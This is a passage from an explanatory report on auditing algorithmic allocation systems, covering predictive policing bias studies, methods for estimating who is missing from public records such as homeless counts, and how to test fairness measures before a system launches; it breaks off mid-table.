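Usaquén had more crime per resident, but Kennedy had more recorded crime. The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match the survey, then removed the ones victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest and had it pick 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometer square. It picked only a fifth as many hot spots in Usaquén as there really were, and too many in Kennedy. In a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it.

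The simulation had no feedback loop, since patrols did not affect the records. Unequal reporting alone was enough to move police away from victims. A much simpler model based on a moving average gave similar results, so the problem did not depend on the choice of algorithm. The finding is relevant to the real city because a model of the same type has been put into use there. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) describes that work in Bogotá.

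Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the true count, but often put them in the wrong squares within a district. If two squares in Usaquén have 10 crimes each and victims report 13% of them, police might by chance hear of none in one square and three in the other. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 0 and 23. At that reporting rate, about a quarter of squares with 10 crimes would have no reports, so their estimates would stay at zero.

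To fix this, the city would need to survey each small area, which would be expensive. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to decide where to look, which is to compare an area's reporting pattern with those of areas that have similar crime records. An unusual pattern may be a reason to investigate, but according to the paper, it is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

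Police also can't infer from a neighborhood's demographics whether its residents underreport crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Other research found that people in poorer neighborhoods were less likely to report simple assaults, but not robberies or aggravated assaults. As with complaints about trees and heating, a correction for underreporting of one problem may be wrong for another.

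### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Simulations can show that a problem is possible, but not how often it occurs. The main field evidence on racial bias comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the effects on crime of this trial and a second one in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later examined the Los Angeles arrests.

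Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the rest, and the officers didn't know which had made the map. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions also did not rise. Inside the boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days, but more crime also occurred in those boxes. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

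This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not suddenly change who was arrested, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair. If the analysts' maps already led to too many arrests of Black and Latino residents, the algorithm could have continued the pattern, and arrests under the two maps would look the same. Brantingham and colleagues say that their study can't determine whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

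The trial also didn't measure stops, searches or brief detentions. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only 1.6% are arrests. The researchers thought it unlikely that the algorithm had increased other contacts without increasing arrests, but they lacked the data to rule it out. Some critics worry that officers become more suspicious of people inside a predicted box, which could lead to more stops even if few end in an arrest.

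A slow feedback loop would also have been hard to detect because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, so any lasting change in the records could have affected both. Akpinar and colleagues also note that researchers in the field trials had ties to PredPol. Those ties make an independent randomized trial more valuable, though they aren't a reason to dismiss the existing one.

The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is fairly weak. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

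### Few correct predictions in Plainfield

Forecasts can also burden residents without finding much crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than 1%, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported to the police.

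The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled. If an officer goes to a predicted location and no crime happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. Plainfield was the only city that provided enough patrol data for this test.

A hit rate below 1% has to be compared with the chance of a crime in an ordinary box. If that chance were 0.1%, a forecast that was right 0.4% of the time would be four times as good as choosing at random. The analysis also missed any crimes that victims didn't report. So the low hit rate doesn't prove that the software was worse than the alternatives, but it does show that an officer should not be more suspicious of a person just because they are standing in a predicted box, since the predicted crime will almost certainly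 not happen there.

### Forecasts and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Most police forces would use some map of past crime anyway, so a fair test compares forecasts with the maps they would replace. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) did this for Baltimore, comparing PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, one based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year.

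They simulated 300 days of patrols with real crime records, under eight combinations of conditions. The city had 40 or 400 officers, the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and the algorithms learned either from detected crimes alone or from detected and reported crimes together. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.5^(number of officers)

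Two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 87.5%. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of all crimes detected. To measure racial fairness, they compared the average share of police that Black and White neighborhoods received, both on its own and relative to their share of crime.

| Number of conditions, out of eight | PredPol | Hot spots, past month | Hot spots, longer history |
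|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in patrols between neighborhoods grew | 8 | 6 | 3 |

On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight conditions. It also had the smallest racial gap in police share in five conditions and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. But patrols became more unequal between neighborhoods in every condition. By the last day, the hot-spot map with the longer history was the most accurate method in six conditions. A city that tested PredPol for a few weeks might choose it for advantages that would later disappear.

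The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly sent police to Black neighborhoods. With all crimes, the trend was toward White neighborhoods in most conditions, and White areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton often got more police than their share of crime justified. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. A city therefore can't predict the direction of the bias from the algorithm alone or from a study of Oakland.

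Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as a complete record of crime and assumed people reported 40% of crimes in every neighborhood. Their simulation therefore can't show the problem Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. It also assumed patrols don't prevent crime. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the conclusion that any particular neighborhood has too many police.

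### Over-watched and under-protected

Police patrols can be a service, a burden or, often, both. Residents are over-watched if police stop, search or monitor them more than crime in the area justifies. They are under-protected if police don't prevent crimes against them or respond properly when they call. In Usaquén, the simulated forecasts would have left victims with too few patrols, while in Oakland they would have repeatedly sent officers to the same minority neighborhoods.

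A neighborhood can be policed too heavily and still get too little help when residents call. Semsar and colleagues describe the protests in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died in 2015 from injuries he suffered in police custody. People protested against heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighborhoods, and against slow and inadequate responses to calls for help.

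Many studies measure fairness by comparing police with crime. The invented example below shows why that isn't enough. Both areas have 10,000 residents.

| | Hillcrest | Dockside |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 200 | 400 |
| Patrol hours | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patrol hours per crime | 5 | 5 |
| Stops that find nothing, per 1,000 residents | 2 | 30 |
| Emergency calls that police answer in time | 90% | 50% |

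Patrol hours per crime are equal, so an auditor who looks only at this figure will find no problem. But people in Dockside are 15 times as likely to be stopped without grounds, and police fail to reach half of those who call in an emergency. Adding patrols might improve response times but lead to even more stops, and cutting patrols might do the opposite. A single score that combined the two burdens could improve because police stopped fewer teenagers, even as more burglary victims got no response from police.

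An audit therefore needs at least two measures. To detect over-watching, it can compare groundless stops as a share of each group's population, which is the false positive share. Police stop records can supply this measure if officers record every stop. To detect under-protection, it can compare the share of crime victims in each group who get no effective help, which is closer to a false negative rate. This requires a survey of victims, because those who never called the police aren't in police records.

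How much people lose when patrols go elsewhere depends on whether patrols reduce crime, and the evidence is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant reduction. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Police there made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so protection doesn't always require many arrests. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes the Pittsburgh experiment, says the researchers chose offenses whose reporting depends less on police presence.

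Residents of different neighborhoods may react differently even to effective patrols. Someone who expects help from the police may welcome a patrol car, while someone officers have repeatedly stopped may avoid the street. Patrol hours and crime figures don't measure these reactions, so a city would have to ask residents about them.

### Who uses these tools in late 2026

Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the country's total, had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used tools that forecast where crime will happen, and 11 had used tools that focus on individuals. Amnesty wants the government to ban such tools, arguing that stop-and-search and intelligence records carry past discrimination into the predictions.

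Greater Manchester Police's XCalibre database profiled people because officers perceived them as gang members, without evidence of any offense. London's Metropolitan Police scored people with a similar system, the gangs violence matrix, but largely dismantled it because of its racist effects. West Midlands Police admitted that its hot-spot predictions were wrong 80% of the time.

The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and that the public would expect them to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. It called hot-spot patrols an effective deterrent. It also said that it was improving police data quality and that it recognized the harm stop and search can do, particularly to Black people. This is a reasonable defense of patrolling places where people ask for help, but it doesn't address places where victims have stopped reporting crimes.

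In March 2022, a House of Lords committee warned of a "vicious circle" in which heavier policing leads to more detected crime and then to more policing. That July, the UK government largely rejected the committee's findings, saying a comprehensive network of checks and balances already existed. Computer Weekly also reports that the European Union has banned some tools that profile individuals, but not those that predict where crime will occur.

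Police in the United States have used place-based forecasts for more than a decade. R Street argues that these forecasts can still be useful if police test them and add safeguards. Newer systems draw on much more than crime reports. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page described an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If officers find something, the stop may look like a success, but nobody learns how often random stops would have found the same thing.

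The British government has proposed buying police technology centrally through a new National Police Service, so that forces can adopt it faster. A shared tool would be easier to audit than dozens of local ones, but any flaw in it could affect the whole country. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), published on November 25, invites evidence on these plans until February 3. The MPs ask how forces are adopting AI and what governance would keep its use proportionate and maintain public confidence, but their questions don't mention predictive policing by name.

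## Checking who is missing from the data

In the Bogotá district of Usaquén, the chamber of commerce asked residents directly and found that only 13% of crime victims had gone to the police. A coverage audit looks for the same kind of gap in any allocation system by estimating what share of each group the records include. Auditors should do this before testing the model, because error rates calculated from incomplete records leave out the same people the system does.

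### Comparing records with an independent count

The most direct method is to count again, more carefully, and divide:

coverage = people in the records ÷ people in the independent count

RAND's professional counters have canvassed Hollywood, Venice and Skid Row every two months for several years, which gives Los Angeles a check on its official homeless count. Santa Monica Daily Press' *RAND says official homeless count misses up to 32 percent of people* compares the two counts by year. The official count, in which volunteers tally the people they see, was within 5% of RAND's in 2022 and 2023. It then fell 26% short in 2024 and 32% short in 2025, so a single check in 2022 would have missed the later undercounts.

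Falling coverage can also exaggerate progress. RAND's *Number of Unhoused Residents Drops Across Three LA Neighborhoods* (2025) found a real drop of 15% in 2024. If coverage falls from 95% to 74% at the same time, a 15% drop looks like a 34% drop.

Uneven coverage can also distort funding. In 2025 the official homeless count captured 81% of the people RAND found in Hollywood but 61% of those it found on Skid Row. If funding followed the official count, Hollywood would get about a third more than Skid Row for each homeless person RAND found. Smith (2025), in *L.A. homeless count falls short, study finds*, warns of this kind of distortion in local and federal funds.

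The shift from tents to rough sleeping may have contributed to the undercount. *Annual Trends Among the Unsheltered in Three Los Angeles Neighborhoods* (Abramson, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people living in tents has fallen 55% since 2021. But 87% of the remaining tents are on Skid Row, where the official count was less accurate than in Hollywood, so the loss of tents probably isn't the whole explanation.

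Planting decoys is a cheaper check. *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness?* describes how trained staff pose as homeless people on the night of the count, then report whether anyone counted them. If counters record 30 of 40 decoys, coverage is about 75%, and a count of 1,500 suggests a true total of 2,000. But the decoys go to places where homeless people are known to stay, so they can't test whether counters miss other places. The method also doesn't estimate coverage separately for each group.

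### Estimating the people on neither of two lists

A city that can't afford a second count may already have two partial lists. Suppose a shelter network has 400 people on its list, an outreach team has 300, and 100 people are on both. A third of the people the outreach team knows also use the shelters. If that is typical of all homeless people in the city, the shelter list covers a third of them:

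estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 100 = 1,200

The lists contain 600 different people (400 + 300 − 100), so about 600 more are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of roughly 1,030 to 1,370. A bigger problem is the assumption that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Outreach workers often bring people to shelters, which inflates the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too small. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) notes that this bias is common in human rights work, and *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) makes a similar point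 about disease surveillance. If outreach teams skip people who already have a shelter bed, the estimate is too large.

An auditor can calculate how much this matters:

people on neither list = odds ratio × (shelter only × outreach only) ÷ both

The odds ratio compares the odds of being on the outreach list for people who are on the shelter list and people who aren't. If it is 1, the lists are independent and the formula gives 600 people on neither list (300 × 200 ÷ 100). If it is 2, there are 1,200 people on neither list and 1,800 in total. If it is 0.5, the total is 900. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) recommends setting plausible limits on the dependence and reporting the resulting range. An auditor who can rule out only odds ratios below 0.5 or above 2 should report a range somewhat wider than 900 to 1,800, to allow for chance.

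The lists may also cover different parts of the city. In this version of the example, most shelters are in the north and most outreach is in the south.

| | North | South | Both areas together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter list | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Outreach list | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| On both lists | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 500 | 1,200 |

Calculating each area separately gives 1,000 people instead of 1,200. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) extends this idea to many characteristics at once. It assumes that two lists are independent only among people with the same recorded characteristics.

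None of this helps count people who avoid both lists. Suppose another 300 people stay away from shelters and outreach workers because they fear the police. They appear on neither list, so the estimate remains 1,200 when the true total is 1,500. The choice of where to look can also leave people out. In *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, Stark, Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) worked in zones known to have homeless people in seven Cambodian cities, so their counts could not include adolescents who slept elsewhere.

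An auditor can test the assumption with a third list. Suppose a street clinic has 200 patients, of whom 40 are on both the shelter and outreach lists, 40 are only on the shelter list, 40 are only on the outreach list and 80 are on neither. The auditor can count all four groups, and the odds ratio among these patients is 2 (40 × 80 ÷ (40 × 40)). If the same ratio holds for people who don't use the clinic, about 1,390 people are on none of the three lists, and the total is nearly 2,070 instead of 1,200. This estimate still relies on an assumption about people nobody has seen. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) develops weaker versions of that assumption for larger numbers of lists, and a way to test how much the answer changes if it is wrong.

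*Estimation of the Frequency of Intravenous Drug Users in Hamadan City, Iran* used three lists, from counseling and testing centers, outreach teams and drop-in centers. It concluded that most people who injected drugs in the city were on none of the lists, but urged caution about this result because of the method's assumptions.

Linking the lists can also introduce error. If the auditor fails to match 20 of the 100 people on both lists because their names are spelled differently, the estimate rises from 1,200 to 1,500. Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, tried several ways of matching an association's register of homeless deaths with the national database of causes of death. An auditor can do the same to see how much the estimate depends on the matching rule.

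### Random checks

A city can estimate how many building problems go unreported by inspecting a random sample of buildings with no complaints. Suppose 20,000 apartment buildings have made no heating complaint this winter, and the housing department visits 300 of them at random. At 200 inspections a week, this takes a week and a half of its inspection capacity. If 15 of the 300 have no heat, the rate is 5%, which suggests about 1,000 cold buildings that nobody reported, with a 95% interval of roughly 600 to 1,600. If inspectors find none, the rate is probably below 1%.

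The department can find more problems by sampling some areas more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total. For example, it might visit one in 20 buildings in neighborhoods where duplicate reports suggest that people are slow to call, and one in 100 elsewhere. Each cold building it finds then counts as 20 in the slow neighborhoods and as 100 elsewhere. If it finds ten in the slow neighborhoods and three elsewhere, the estimate is 500 cold buildings (10 × 20 + 3 × 100). Without the correction, the slow neighborhoods would seem to have most of the cold buildings, when they have an estimated 200 of the 500.

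A random sample can include only what is on the list the city samples from. A register of apartment buildings won't include a garage where a family lives. To find such homes, inspectors would have to choose blocks at random and look at everything on each block.

### Asking outreach workers

Outreach workers, school nurses and food bank volunteers meet people who aren't on any list. Asking them whom they see regularly but never find in the database takes little effort, and they may know why those people are missing. A nurse might explain that families living in motels don't register with homeless services because they don't think of themselves as homeless.

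The city can turn these impressions into a rough measurement. Suppose 20 workers each look up the next 25 people they meet and write down only whether the person has a record. If 150 of the 500 don't, coverage among the people these workers meet is about 70%. Coverage is probably lower among people who also avoid the workers, so the results are most useful for deciding where to count next, such as the motels.

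### Inferring a missing group label

If nobody recorded ethnicity, an auditor can estimate it from surname and address:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ group's share of people with the surname × share of the group who live in the area

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the auditor calculates the product for each group and scales the products to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and Black residents are four times as likely as White residents to live in the person's neighborhood. The chance that the person is Black is then 0.4 × 4 ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%.

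These probabilities can be accurate and still give the wrong gap between groups. In this invented city, the auditor knows only people's neighborhoods.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| People who need a service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, Black | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, White | 200 | 800 |
| People served | 100 | 200 |

If everyone in a neighborhood has the same chance of being served, the program serves 12% of Black residents and 18% of White residents, a gap of 6 points. An auditor who assigns each person their most likely race will count everyone in Eastside as Black and everyone in Westside as White, and will report a gap of 10 points. Counting each person partly in each group, weighted by the probability that they belong to it, gives the correct gap of 6 points.

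But suppose White residents are 10 points more likely to be served than Black residents in the same neighborhood. The program would serve 8% of Black and 18% of White residents in Eastside, and 12% and 22% in Westside. The true gap would be 12.4 points, but the table would look the same, so the two methods would still estimate gaps of 10 and 6 points. Inferring labels from addresses is therefore least reliable when staff treat neighbors differently, which is one of the things an audit should find.

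Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that such data generally fits more than one possible gap, and they propose calculating the whole range. Here the range is too wide to be useful, because all 300 people served could be White or all could be Black, so the gap could be as large as 30 points in either direction. The range is more informative when neighborhoods are more segregated. If Eastside were 95% Black and Westside 95% White, White residents would be between 0 and 20 points more likely to be served, and the auditor could rule out that the program favors Black residents. Asking a random sample of clients to state their ethnicity voluntarily would usually narrow the range more than improving the guesses based on their names.

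### People with reasons to stay unrecorded

Inferring a label for someone, or listing them as missing from the records, creates new information about them that they may have chosen not to give. A woman hiding from a violent partner, for example, may not want any agency to know her address.

Immigration rules give some families a new reason to avoid housing records. A final HUD rule, due to take effect on December 14, 2026, requires citizenship or immigration status checks for applicants and recipients of all ages in the programs it covers, according to NoticeWatch's *Housing and Community Development Act of 1980* (2026). CBS News' *Public housing residents must prove immigration status under new HUD rule* (2026) reports that families in which some members lack eligible status have been able to live together in federally funded housing since 1995. They receive reduced assistance, which under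 the rule would last only while HUD's programs verify everyone's status. Associated Press' *States sue HUD over a rule that could cut off housing aid* (2026) reports that 21 states have sued over the rule. If eligible members of these families stop applying, later records may understate their need for housing.

An auditor usually needs only the number of people missing from the data, so counters can tally people without taking names. For the two-list method, an independent organization can match the names, return only the totals and delete the matched file. For federal homelessness databases, HUD's *CoC Program HMIS Manual* (2025) already lets organizations that serve victims of violence enter a geographic code and zip code instead of a full project address. Small totals can also identify people, so a city should not publish a map showing three undocumented families in one building.

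Staying unrecorded keeps people from getting some services. A warming center can admit people without asking their names, but a city can't rank someone for an apartment without a record of them. The city can explain what a record would be used for and who could see it, then let the person decide whether to be recorded. This works only if the explanation is true and likely to stay true, and a local agency can't promise what a future federal rule will require.

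### When a category is no longer collected

In April 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing "gender identity" and "sexual orientation" from its housing regulations and replacing "gender" with "sex", including in rules on recordkeeping and reporting. The proposal defines sex as an immutable biological classification and would let shelters with shared bedrooms or bathrooms ask for evidence of a person's sex. HUD argues that its 2016 rule, which required shelters to place people according to their gender identity, exceeded its legal authority, put homeless women at risk and burdened religious shelters. It acknowledges that some people would lose access to the shelters they prefer.

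Comments on the proposed rule closed on June 29 (Federal Register, 2026). *NLIHC Urges HUD to Withdraw Proposed Equal Access Rule* (Blackwell and Kelkar, 2026) counts more than 23,000 by July 1. NLIHC is the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group that opposes the proposed rule. The rule was still a proposal on August 3, when *House and Senate Democrats Send Letters to HUD* (Kelkar and Blackwell, 2026) reported that more than 110 members of the House had asked HUD to withdraw it. HUD had already stopped enforcing the 2016 rule in February 2025, according to *HUD Proposes to Rescind LGBTQ+ Anti-Discrimination Protections in HUD Programs* (NLIHC, 2026).

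The data had already changed as well. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness's *2026 HMIS Data Standards Summary* (2025) explains that HUD removed gender from its standard homelessness data, added sex, and stopped requiring anyone to record sexual orientation. These standards took effect in October 2025, so withdrawing the proposed rule would not bring the missing field back.

Which gender and sexual orientation data remain depends on the place. All Chicago's *2026 Data Standards Overview* announced that users would no longer be able to view or report on either, so earlier years can't be audited unless someone kept a copy. State of Indiana's *FY2026 HMIS Data Standards Updates* kept both as optional fields. An optional field is better than none, but if people who expect bad treatment leave it blank, an audit may miss the clients it most needs to find. Multnomah County's *Frequently Asked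 Questions* (2025) explains that the Oregon county's own data plan doesn't require the new question about sex, though federal funders do.

Suppose a city has 5,000 homeless clients, 50 of them transgender, and it houses 10% of the transgender clients and 30% of the others. If the data doesn't record who is transgender, an auditor sees an overall rate of 29.8%, and comparing rates by sex won't isolate the problem. National reporting no longer allows even a comparison by sex. LAist's *Homelessness is down in California and across the country* (2026) reports that the latest federal homelessness report has no gender breakdown, while the previous one counted 39% women and 60% men and had categories for transgender and non-binary people.

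Outside surveys can provide some of the information missing from a city's data. *New Research Shows Transgender People Face Widespread Shelter Discrimination* (Blackwell, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of 92,000 transgender people that found disproportionately high rates of homelessness and shelter discrimination. These findings give a city good reason to check its own shelters, but it can't learn from a national survey which of its shelters turn people away or whether its ranking system places transgender people lower.

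There is an argument for not asking people about their gender identity. In 2012, HUD generally prohibited housing providers from asking, which spared applicants intrusive questions. HUD's *Equal Access in Accordance With an Individual's Gender Identity* (2016) ended that ban so that providers could make sure they were complying with the new rule. Someone who fears how an agency will use the answer may still prefer to leave the field blank. A voluntary survey, separate from case files, could measure unequal treatment with less risk to each person than a permanent database field.

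The new standards also dropped the field that recorded whether a client needed translation. Without it, auditors will find it harder to check whether people who speak little English wait longer for housing.

### Groups too small to measure

Even if the city restored the missing label, 50 transgender clients might be too few for a firm conclusion. Suppose an audit finds that a program missed 24 of the 60 deaf people who needed it. The false negative rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 53%. If the rate for hearing people is 30%, the auditor can't tell whether the program misses deaf people more often.

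A comparison needs roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. With 60 people in each group, the chance is only about 20%. Adding thousands of hearing people would still leave it below 50%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 deaf people.

These numbers include only people who need the service. If a fifth of a group needs help, the auditor needs records on about 1,750 of its members to find 350 who do. Groups defined by a combination of traits, such as deaf women over 60, are even smaller. An auditor who finds "no significant difference" for such a group should also publish the interval, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for equal treatment.

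Pooling data enlarges the sample but can hide the problem. Combining six years of records would give a sample of 360 deaf people, but it would average a recent failure with years when the program worked. Combining groups can be worse. Suppose the program missed 24 of 60 deaf people (40%) and 84 of 300 people with other disabilities (28%). The combined rate is 108 of 360, or 30%, the same as for people without disabilities.

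A compromise is to shrink each group's rate toward the overall average, as a model does when it predicts a person's need. A group's own rate gets more weight when the group is larger or when true rates vary more between groups. If true rates typically differ from the average by about 6 points, the weight for the 60 deaf people is about 0.47, and their estimated rate falls from 40% to about 35%. This reduces false alarms, which matters if an auditor tests dozens of groups. But if the program really does miss 40% of deaf people, the adjusted rate shows only about half of the gap between them and the average.

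With a group this small, someone can also read the files of the 24 missed cases, which might take a few days. If 15 of those people lost their place because the only way to confirm an appointment was by phone, the city can fix that without waiting for data on another 290 deaf people.

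## Testing who gains and who loses before launch

A distributional audit tests how a system's benefits, burdens and errors fall on different groups, instead of checking only the average result. Once a city has estimated who is missing from its records, it can use that estimate to test a new system before the system affects anyone. A sensible order is:

1. Name the harm the system could do, and to whom.
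2. Choose a measure that counts this harm.
3. Decide which people belong in the measure's denominator.
4. Replay past cases with the real budget and cutoff.
5. Break the results down by group and by combinations of groups.
6. Compare them with the results of the existing procedure.
7. Run a shadow test, in which the system scores live cases but its output affects nobody.
8. Set rules for stopping the system, before anyone has seen the results.

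### Whose harm to measure

In 2018 Austria's employment service began piloting AMAS, a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The agency would give less support to people with good chances and send those with very poor chances to outside providers, so most of its own help would go to people in the middle. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agency wastes money if it trains someone who would have found a job anyway. For jobseekers, the worse error is a prediction that they will find work without help when they won't. An auditor who counted only wasted training would miss the people who needed help and didn't get it.

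Critics had objected that the published formula lowered women's predicted chances of work, although in this system a lower score could bring more support. When the researchers tested the model on young jobseekers in Vienna, it misclassified more than 30% of them and tended to wrongly place women in the group with good chances, which had low priority for help. It is hard to tell which errors hurt women without knowing what each score leads to.

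The choice of fairness measure depends on the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a score triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates when it leads to detention. A clinical score has to be calibrated if a doctor applies one threshold to everyone. A fraud flag technically triggers a second look too, but one that burdens the claimant, so the auditor should start from what happens to people, whatever the agency calls the step.

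### Who belongs in the denominator

In this example, two groups need supportive housing, but the city's records cover 90% of one group and 40% of the other.

| | Well-recorded group | Poorly recorded group |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, people in the records | 360 | 40 |
| People the city houses | 80 | 8 |
| Share housed, among people in the records | 22% | 20% |
| Share housed, among people in need | 20% | 8% |

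Among everyone in need, members of the well-recorded group are 2.5 times as likely to get housing as members of the other group. But an auditor who has only the records will find a gap of two percentage points and probably approve the system.

Changing the scores would do little about this. If the city housed one more person from the poorly recorded group, the gap among people in the records would disappear, but only 9% of the group's members in need would be housed. To house 20% of them, the city would have to house half of the 40 people it knows about, and the 60 it doesn't know about would still get nothing, so it would do better to look for them.

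The number of people in need is an estimate, so the auditor should repeat the calculation across its plausible range. If the poorly recorded group has anywhere from 80 to 150 people in need, between 5% and 10% of them get housing, and the conclusion is the same at both ends of the range.

### Why a system can't pass every fairness test

The COMPAS score estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true, and that the second led to the first because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39%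 of White defendants reoffended.

The reason is an identity that holds for any system that flags people. Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows an example with 1,000 people in each group.

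| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| People without the outcome | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 4% |

Calibration differs slightly from equal precision because it applies to each score separately, while precision covers everyone above the cutoff. If most flagged people in one group score 90% and most in the other score 65%, precision will differ even though the scores are calibrated. Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With the same 50% cutoff, the first group has a false positive rate of 26.7% and a false negative rate of 28.2%, compared with 9.3% and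 52.6% for the second.

Lowering the cutoff to 30% for the group with the lower base rate makes both error rates nearly equal across the groups. It also roughly doubles the share of that group the system flags, from about 21% to 41%. The change helps people the system would have missed if a flag brings housing, but if a flag starts a fraud investigation, groundless investigations in that group rise from about 65 to 188 per 1,000 members, and nobody in the other group is better off.

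Some researchers think auditors should not try to equalize false positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses the example of a calibrated tool that predicts whether people are tall. Because more men than women are tall, the tool will have a higher false positive rate for men, even though it doesn't overestimate their height compared with women's. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the false positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. Suppose the city in the table scores another 300 honest people from the group with the higher base rate and flags none of them. The group's false positive rate falls from 17% to 12%, but the same 120 people still face an investigation.

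These are good reasons not to treat a gap in false positive rates as proof of bias. But the argument depends on the recorded base rates being accurate, and in city data they often reflect who officials checked. If the true base rate is the same for both groups, the conflict between fairness measures exists only in the records. An auditor should therefore test the base rates, for example with random checks, before telling a city council that it has to choose between those measures.

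An audit that relies on biased labels can pass a biased system, whichever measure it uses. The target in Los Angeles could lead to this because it left out harm that never reached a county agency.

### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Error rates count every mistake as equally bad, but losing $500 hurts a poor household more than a comfortable one. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) proposes judging a system by the welfare it produces, as judged by someone who doesn't know which of the affected people they will be. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) recommends focusing on the fairness measure that most affects people's absolute welfare, and giving up accuracy only to the extent that this helps the worst-off.

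An auditor can do this by multiplying each person's gain by a weight. One family of weights in Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, applied to income, is:

weight = income^(γ − 1)

If γ is 1, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If γ is 0, the weight is 1 ÷ income, so a dollar for a household living on $10,000 a year counts three times as much as a dollar for one living on $30,000. In this invented example, a city compares two ways of distributing rent relief:

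| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain for 100 households living on $10,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
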